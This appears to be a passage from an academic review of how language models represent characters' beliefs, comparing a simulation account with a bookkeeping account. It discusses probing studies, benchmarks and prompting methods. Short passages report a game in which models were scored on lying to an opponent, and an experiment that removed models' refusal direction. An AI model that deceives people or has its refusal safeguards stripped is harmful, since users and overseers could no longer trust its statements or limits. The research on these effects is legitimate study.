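The temperature outside and the thickness of the ice on a pond would therefore count as two interacting agents. Ehrlich and colleagues accept this, and say that whether such a description is useful depends on how complex the separate parts are. If each "agent" has to remember the entire history, splitting the process in two does not make the description simpler.

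Shai and colleagues also found that transformers tend to represent things separately even when they aren't fully separable. They added noise that made an ideal reader's beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so that separate estimates lost information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later used more. So a factored representation of two characters would be weak evidence that the model treats them as agents, and even weaker evidence that it reasons from either one's point of view.

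### Agents the reader sees only in part

Every agent in the main experiments emits a visible token on every turn, so none is silent. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks on sequences that leave out one agent's actions, although those actions still affect the other agent. They call this coarse-graining. To calculate the probability of what remains, the reader has to add up the possibilities for the missing action x:

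W(y) = Σₓ T(y | x) ⊗ U(x | y)

T and U are the rules that update the reader's beliefs about each agent, and ⊗ combines them. Each term in the sum keeps the agents separate, but the sum as a whole usually does not.

Suppose that in a story, Noor pours away the milk, and the reader doesn't know whether Ben told Noor about the swap or Noor noticed it alone. If the reader later learns that Ben didn't know about the swap, it becomes more likely that Noor noticed it alone. So the reader can no longer update their beliefs about Ben without also updating their beliefs about Noor.

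In the experiment, each agent had five memory states. Hiding either agent's actions raised the number of dimensions an ideal reader needs from 8 to about 22. In the trained networks, the number rose from an average of 16 to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons. However, the effect depended on the cutoff. It appeared when the researchers counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% or 99% of the variation, but not 80%. In the weakest case, the count rose only from 10 to 12.

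These results probably matter little for ordinary false-belief stories. Noor never speaks, but the narrator reports what Noor does and sees. When the text determines what every character thinks, estimating each character's beliefs separately loses no information. Missing information therefore can't explain why OLMo 2 13B confused Marta's view with David's, since the story describes what both of them saw.

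The theory suggests that models will separate characters less cleanly when a text leaves out what they saw or told each other. A probe might still recover Noor's belief in such a text, because the joint belief contains the belief about each character. But editing Noor's belief could also change what the model predicts about Ben.

### Belief states in pretrained models

All of these networks learned from the artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave such sequences as prompts to six pretrained models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt consisted of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes on later activations recovered the belief states, with an R² between 0.83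 and 0.99 at the best layer.

The main confound is that a belief state determines the next-token probabilities through a linear formula:

p = ηM

M lists how likely each hidden state is to emit each token, so multiplying the beliefs by M gives the next-token predictions. A probe that seems to detect beliefs might therefore be detecting these predictions, which any good predictor must represent. For Mess3, the beliefs can also be calculated linearly from the predictions, so no linear probe can tell the two apart.

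Balcells and colleagues designed three other families of processes for which predictions don't generally determine beliefs. In two of them, the activations predicted the belief states better than the true next-token probabilities did, so a representation of those probabilities can't fully explain the result. In the third, most models showed this for only about half of the versions.

Interventions gave less decisive evidence. Editing the belief state moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implies, but the part of the edit that directly changes next-token probabilities could explain this. The researchers also made edits that left those probabilities unchanged. These altered representations in later layers, but it is unresolved whether they affect predictions of later tokens. The patching by Ehrlich and colleagues has the same weakness, because they measured only its effect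 on the next prediction.

Belief states are harder to find in more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the steering occasionally switched to a neighbouring one. A 110-million-parameter model trained on this text represented the belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text where the steering could jump to any other direction, reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction rather than from learning how the directions follow one another.

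*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief states in a pretrained model reading natural text with no planted variable. Only one candidate had support from both prediction and intervention. None of these studies of language models looked for separate belief states about two characters in the same story.

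## Is this a simulated perspective or bookkeeping over propositions?

A network can represent two agents separately without reasoning from either one's point of view, so both the simulated-perspective reading and the bookkeeping reading remain possible. Philosophers and psychologists have debated a similar question about people since the 1980s, and their theories help make the two readings precise enough to test.

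### Theories of how people read minds

The philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by using their own reasoning. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes this as asking how one would behave in the other person's position, with that person's beliefs and desires. To predict Noor, you set aside what you know about the almond milk, ask yourself what is in the pitcher, and attribute the answer to Noor. The method depends on your mind working much like Noor's.

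Theory-theory holds that people apply general knowledge about minds instead, such as the rule that someone who misses a change still believes what was true before it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compared children to scientists, who form theories and revise them when they fail. Cuzzolin objects that storing a very large number of theories about other people would be wasteful.

Alan Leslie proposed that the mind has a specialised mechanism for representing other minds. Its fixed format links an agent, an attitude and a content, such as Noor, "believes", and "the pitcher contains oat milk". Because the format keeps the attitude separate from the content, the same content can also appear under "hopes" or "pretends".

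Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly described a minimal theory of mind that could let infants and animals pass many false-belief tasks without any concept of belief. It links an agent, an object and a location. For example, if Maxi last encountered the chocolate in the cupboard, Maxi will act as if it is still there. The triple of character, object and state that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B has almost the same form.

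These theories suggest three ways for a model to answer a question about a character c, who has the information I_c:

- Simulated perspective: answer = f(I_c), where f is the process by which the model reaches conclusions of its own.
- Theory: answer = g(I_c), where g is a separate set of rules about how people form beliefs.
- Bookkeeping: answer = M(c, x), where M is a table with an entry for each character c and object x.

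The bookkeeping reading must also explain how the table gets filled in. If the model uses a simple rule, such as "whoever misses a change keeps the old entry", then bookkeeping amounts to a minimal theory of mind. All three methods give the same answer about Noor, that she expects oat milk. To tell them apart, we need questions whose answers would not already be in the table.

### Do consequences follow inside the character's view?

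Suppose Noor knows that a customer is allergic to almonds. Noor should conclude that the cappuccino is safe, although the story never says so. A simulation would reach this conclusion the same way the model reasons from facts, while a table of Noor's beliefs would include it only if something had worked it out. Theory-theory can also explain the conclusion, using the rule that people usually see the obvious consequences of what they believe. A model that attributes the conclusion to Noor would therefore be stronger evidence against bare bookkeeping than for simulation.

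People bring background knowledge into a character's view. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, showed this with a story from the ToMi dataset in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object out of a basket. The official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of people's answers matched this. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, because a pantry is probably in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple arrive.

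Sclar and colleagues treated this as a flaw in the stories and fixed it by adding sentences about where each container is. But it would make a good test of a model, because an entry linking Ethan, the object and the basket would be the same in both stories. A model that changed its answer as people do would be using more than that entry.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* doesn't answer the question, because it tests only what a character believes, not the actions that would follow. Steele and colleagues' rule about coloured objects didn't involve beliefs.

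A different kind of inference could test for a minimal theory of mind. Butterfill and Apperly predicted that such a system would fail when a belief depends on how someone thinks of an object. If Anna sees a cup go into a drawer but doesn't know that it is Ben's present, she has no reason to look there for the present. A system that used a table with one entry for Anna and that object would still predict that she looks there. Steele and colleagues say this dependence most sharply distinguishes belief from the other contexts they studied, though they didn't test it.

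### Do belief and desire combine to yield action?

Andreas describes the people who write texts with the belief–desire–intention model, in which an agent with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I and then produces an utterance U:

I ~ p(I | B, D),  U ~ p(U | I)

Andreas also suggests how to tell a belief from a desire inside a system. A belief carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is independent of those observations but carries information about what the agent does.

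A test could vary the character's belief and desire separately. Noor would believe the pitcher contains oat milk in some stories and almond milk in others, and the customer would want one or the other. Noor should pour from the pitcher when the believed milk matches the order and go back to the fridge when it doesn't. Copying the believed milk into the answer wouldn't work, because the same belief leads to pouring in one story and to the fridge in another. BigToM's paired stories change what the character sees but keep the desire fixed, so they don't include this comparison.

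*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) comes closer, with a game in which the model and a teammate play against another team. The text describes who puts what into which container and who leaves the room, then specifies which player must name a container's contents. A correct answer earns a point. Before the player answers, the model can pass, or it can give up half a point to tell someone what a container holds or to ask someone. It should therefore tell its teammate only if the teammate would otherwise get the answer wrong.

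Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to choose immediately. The best models did almost perfectly when they could write out their reasoning first. The table covers a group of models that chose immediately and at least partly succeeded at the game. The last column shows their scores when a list of what each player knew or believed replaced the story.

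| What the model must do | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only when it lacks the answer itself | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Tell a mistaken teammate, but not one who knows | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Tell a teammate with a false belief, but not one with a true belief | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Lie to an opponent only when it would help | 14.8% | 28.6% |

The rule "tell anyone who has left" works for the task in the second row but not for the one in the third, though both seem to require the same skill. In the second task, the teammate who knows the answer was in the room for the last change. In the third, the teammate with a true belief has also left the room, but nothing relevant has changed since, or the object is back where it was. A model following the rule would score about 100% on the second task and 50% on the third, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

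When Ackerman asked models what a mistaken teammate believed was in the container, they answered correctly 99.7% of the time. They could evidently report the belief, but they didn't reliably use it when choosing what to do. This doesn't show that they would mispredict the teammate's own action, because they were choosing their own moves in an unfamiliar game and, without written reasoning, tended to share information even when they shouldn't.

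The last row suggests that correct records of a character's beliefs aren't enough for every task that uses them. Models that correctly identified an opponent's beliefs still rarely told a useful lie. Training that discourages lying may partly explain this, so the result is weak evidence about how the models represent those beliefs.

### Does the model use the same machinery for itself?

On the simulation reading, the model works out what Noor thinks with the same process it uses to reach its own conclusions. Theory-theory leads to a related prediction about self-knowledge. If people understand their own minds with the theory they apply to others, as Gopnik argued, they should have similar success with both.

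The models Ackerman tested did well at judging what a teammate knew, but scored close to the 50% chance level at judging whether they themselves lacked information. The ten people who played the game did about equally well at both. Across models that chose immediately, success at judging their own lack of information was unrelated to success at any of the other tasks.

The result fits poorly with theory-theory and with Goldman's version of simulation theory, in which people start by recognising their own mental states. Gordon's version doesn't require this. But the two tasks also give the model different information. The story describes both the change a teammate misses and the teammate's absence, but it leaves out whatever happens in the room while the player is outside. A system that compares entries could detect that a teammate's entry is out of date, but it might not detect that an entry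 is missing.

This fits bookkeeping fairly well, though a model doing bookkeeping could also apply the rule about leaving the room to itself. It is also debatable whether the "you" in the game is the model itself or another character it has to play. Models that called the player "I" in their written reasoning did better, up to a point, than those that wrote "you", so taking the player's perspective may help, but this is only a correlation.

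In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests from three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models then rated themselves higher on consciousness, agency and having a soul, but their scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks didn't change significantly. Calling yourself conscious is very different from holding a belief about the world, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk, so this result leaves open whether models use one mechanism for their own beliefs and other people's.

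A more direct test would use facts learned in training, such as where the 2026 World Cup final is held. Researchers could find directions that change the model's own answer and check whether the same directions change its answer about what James believes. Even a positive result could show only that the two answers share a format. To show that they share a process, researchers would need to disrupt one of the model's ways of reasoning and find that its predictions about James went wrong in the same way. Goldman relied on similar evidence from people with brain damage who had lost both an emotion and the ability to recognise it in others.

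### What kind of mistakes does the model make?

Models seem to use much of the same machinery for beliefs, paintings and photographs. This looks bad for Leslie's proposal, since machinery specific to minds would have favoured it. It also looks bad for simulation, because a photograph has no point of view to adopt. But on Heal's version of simulation, we simulate people largely by making a supposition and thinking about the same subject they are. To work out what Noor would conclude about oat milk, you suppose that the pitcher contains it and think about oat milk. The same ability would handle hypotheticals, so Heal's version predicts some shared machinery.

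Mistakes about characters may be more informative. A model that simulates a character's perspective has to exclude facts the character doesn't know, and when it fails, it will attribute those facts to the character. A model that keeps records of beliefs is more likely to confuse one record with another. Mistral-7B often reported the real state of affairs instead of the character's belief, which looks like a failed simulation. OLMo 2 13B's predictions about Marta shifted with what David had missed, which looks more like retrieving the wrong record.

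Neither pattern is decisive, because a model that doesn't track characters will also answer with what is real, and a model that simulates perspectives could start from the wrong person's information. Evidence that the model represents characters separately doesn't help either, because both readings require it to.

### The case for bookkeeping

Bookkeeping can clearly solve the standard tasks, because Sclar and colleagues built a program that solves them this way. SymbolicToM gives each character a graph in which people, objects and places are points and facts are the links between them. It works through a story as follows:

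1. For each sentence, a language model states the resulting situation, such as "The celery is in the box", and the program adds this to a graph of what is really true.
2. The program looks for witnesses, the characters whose points in the graph are connected to the new fact.
3. It updates the witnesses' graphs, including those of what the witnesses think about one another. Everyone else's graph stays the same.
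4. To find out where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, it selects the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes, retrieves the sentences behind it, and asks a language model "Where is the celery?"

This raised GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi by 38 percentage points, to 92%, without further training. But with n characters and beliefs nested m levels deep, the program may need nᵐ graphs, or 25 for five characters and two levels.

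Language models may organise nested beliefs more simply than SymbolicToM does. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* contrasts SymbolicToM with a model that reused its ordinary value slot for nested beliefs, and describes the model as reusing one-level machinery instead of building a nested graph.

There is also evidence of something like a filing system inside models. Steele and colleagues varied an object E and the context S in which the text described it, such as reality or a painting. The activation for each combination was close to a sum:

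h(E, S) ≈ h₀ + a_E + b_S

Here h₀ is an average, a_E depends only on the object, and b_S depends only on the context. This decomposition accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in three models. The object and context terms work much like the row and column of a table, but we can infer little from this structure about how the model uses the information.

A recent study of benchmarks, *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), seems to strengthen the case. In the study, a language model translated each story into a list of formal actions. A program then checked whether each action was possible and recorded the resulting state, and the language model used this record to answer the question. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on two benchmarks about people's beliefs and goals.

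| What GPT-4o works from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| The list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The list and the checked states | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People, for comparison | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked "bookkeeping rather than inference". Parsing the story into a list of actions produced most of the improvement, adding 16 points on MMToM-QA and 38 on MuMa-ToM. Checked states added another 11 and 9 points, removing a little under half of the remaining errors. Parsing and state tracking together therefore account for most of the difficulty.

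The program also does a large part of the false-belief task for the model by recording which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. Ackerman's lists do the same by stating what each player knows. Both studies show that models do much better when they don't have to work out who has which information. A simulation needs that information too, so people who think models simulate perspectives can accept the result.

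Yi and colleagues inspected 40 remaining failures and found that 27 were errors of reasoning despite a correct record. In one, Karen opened the microwave, saw some chips and left them there. The model concluded that she was looking for chips, although leaving them suggests she wasn't. The record contained the necessary facts, but interpreting them correctly required considering why Karen would leave the chips.

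### The case for simulation

SimToM, a prompting method by Alex Wilf and colleagues, is named after simulation theory. As Yi and colleagues summarise it, the method reduces the story to the events the character could observe, and the model then answers from this shorter story. For Noor, the shorter story would leave out the almond milk, and the question would become an ordinary one about what is in the pitcher.

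Once the story contains only Noor's information, the model answers with the same process it would use for questions about facts, which matches the definition of a simulated perspective given above, f(I_c). A defender of bookkeeping could reply that the hard part is deciding which events to keep, and that this is record-keeping. A prompt's success also doesn't show that models do the same thing internally without it.

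The shared value slot can also support simulation. If a model reuses its own representation of milk to work out what Noor thinks, "oat milk" should have the same format in Noor's belief as in reality. Separate formats would have counted against simulation more than against bookkeeping. But an efficient bookkeeping table would also use one format for "oat milk" wherever it appears, so the finding doesn't favour either account.

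A stronger argument is that simple stories don't require a model to simulate a character's perspective. When a story has two characters and two drinks, looking up the answer takes less computation than reconstructing anyone's reasoning, and training would presumably favour the simpler method. A detective novel might require simulation, because to predict whom the detective will accuse, the model has to draw conclusions from the clues the detective has seen and ignore those known only to the reader. There would be far too many possible conclusions to work out in advance for every character.

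Heal's point about subject matter also applies to theory-theory. Suppose Noor has to work out how many cartons of milk are left. No general rule about minds gives the number, so anyone predicting Noor's answer has to do the sum. A model would probably use its ordinary arithmetic for this and attribute the result to Noor.

This argument explains why a model might simulate a character's perspective in some cases, but it provides no evidence that any model does. The experiments that located mechanisms used short stories in which a lookup was enough, and Prakash and colleagues found a lookup.

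### When does a representation count as a belief?

Under both readings, the model represents a belief, so we also need to know what would justify that description. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four criteria for a model's own beliefs. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The last column below adapts the criteria to a belief the model attributes to Noor.

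| Criterion | The model's own belief | A belief attributed to Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | Matches what Noor has reason to believe, true or not |
| Coherence | Obeys logic and survives rewording | Does so within Noor's view, but may conflict with the facts or with Ben's view |
| Uniformity | Allows the same decoding method across subjects | Also allows it across characters and kinds of story |
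| Use | Guides the model's output as a belief should | Guides predictions about Noor but not statements about the milk |

(Prakash and colleagues' summary of earlier work appears to swap the descriptions of this paper and of Bortoletto and colleagues. The four criteria are Herrmann and Levinstein's, while Bortoletto and colleagues found that belief representations are brittle when prompts change.)

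Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no criterion is enough on its own. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not". BigToM's wording may allow a similar confusion.

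Coherence can't identify the model's own beliefs, as Farquhar and colleagues showed for contrast-consistent search. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "most Westerners believe this sentence", which describes a belief the model attributes to other people but can be about as coherent as truth.

For characters, the logic itself has to change. If p is a statement and P is the model's own degree of belief, then

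P(p) + P(not p) = 1

But Noor may have no opinion at all. If P is now the probability that Noor has a certain belief, the rule becomes

P(Noor believes p) + P(Noor believes not p) ≤ 1

If Bob has never looked into the cup, the model should give a probability near zero both to Bob believing that it contains coffee and to Bob believing that it doesn't. Contrast-consistent search would penalise this correct answer heavily, because it requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. A test of attributed beliefs therefore needs to allow for characters who have no belief either way.

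Use is probably the criterion with the best support, since steering and interchange interventions change the model's answers about characters. The evidence would be more convincing if editing Noor's belief also changed Noor's predicted actions and left the model's statements about the pitcher unchanged. Accuracy is moderate in the models that Zhu and colleagues probed. Uniformity is doubtful, because Prakash and colleagues found that the pointer used different directions in two sets of stories. Coherence is the least tested. For example, nobody has checked whether the probes for Noor's beliefs give compatible results for "the pitcher contains oat milk", its negation, and a longer sentence that includes the original statement.

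The evidence on models' own beliefs is more favourable. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria using probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models distinguished true from false sentences well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, models can have attitudes towards propositions.

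None of this automatically applies to silent characters. A direction that separates true from false sentences does not indicate whose view a sentence expresses, so to attribute a belief, the model must also connect it to the right character.

### Could a simulation be built from records?

Cuzzolin notes that several writers on human mind-reading want to move beyond the choice between theory and simulation. The case for doing so may be even stronger for language models. SymbolicToM looks like pure bookkeeping until its last step, when a language model is given only the sentences in one character's graph and the question of where the celery is. SymbolicToM selects those sentences with a program, while SimToM uses a prompt, but in both methods the model then answers as if the character's information were all there was.

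A transformer could do something similar internally. Lookbacks would retrieve what Noor saw, and later layers would draw conclusions from it using the same computations they use for facts. The records would be the input to a simulation, and its conclusion could become a new record.

The distinction would still matter for particular steps. Retrieving "oat milk" from the place where the story mentions it is bookkeeping, even if a simulation uses the result. Working out that Noor will think the drink is safe for someone with an almond allergy is simulation if the model uses its ordinary reasoning about allergies. A model might do both in a single answer, so researchers would have to look for each separately, and so far they have looked mainly at retrieval.

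### Does the character exist inside the computation?

The bookkeeping reading doesn't mean that there is nothing about Noor in the network. Some critics describe language models as little more than look-up tables for text memorised in training. A record of Noor's belief is different, because the model has to build it while reading a new story. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

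- The state carries information about that thing.
- The system can exploit the information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The first condition is easy to meet. It requires only that the mutual information between the state R and the thing z, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, be above zero:

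I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the state, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. If half the statements are true for Noor and a probe's errors are evenly spread, 78% accuracy corresponds to about 0.24 bits of the one bit needed to determine whether each statement is true for her.

The other conditions are more demanding. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses the map to find out about it. Interventions suggest that models use their records of characters. Models are most likely to fail the condition about small changes, because their answers depend so much on wording. Yetman leaves open whether such representations are beliefs.

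On the bookkeeping interpretation, the network contains entries about what Noor believes, roughly as a shop's accounts contain entries about a customer, but nothing there holds those beliefs. This describes only how the model processes text about Noor, not how it might write Noor's dialogue.

The simulation reading implies more than the bookkeeping reading. The network would briefly contain a process that draws the conclusion Noor would draw from the information Noor has. It wouldn't follow that Noor feels or wants anything, or persists until the next mention. People who work out what a friend will think of a film don't create a second person in their heads, even if simulation theory is right about how they do it. Arguing that a simulated character is more than this would require a theory of which processes make a mind, and neither reading includes one.

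Asking a model whether Noor has experiences would probably tell us little about how it tracks what Noor believes. When Kim and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the models attributed more mind to themselves, to robots and to natural things such as the ocean, without a significant change in their theory-of-mind scores.
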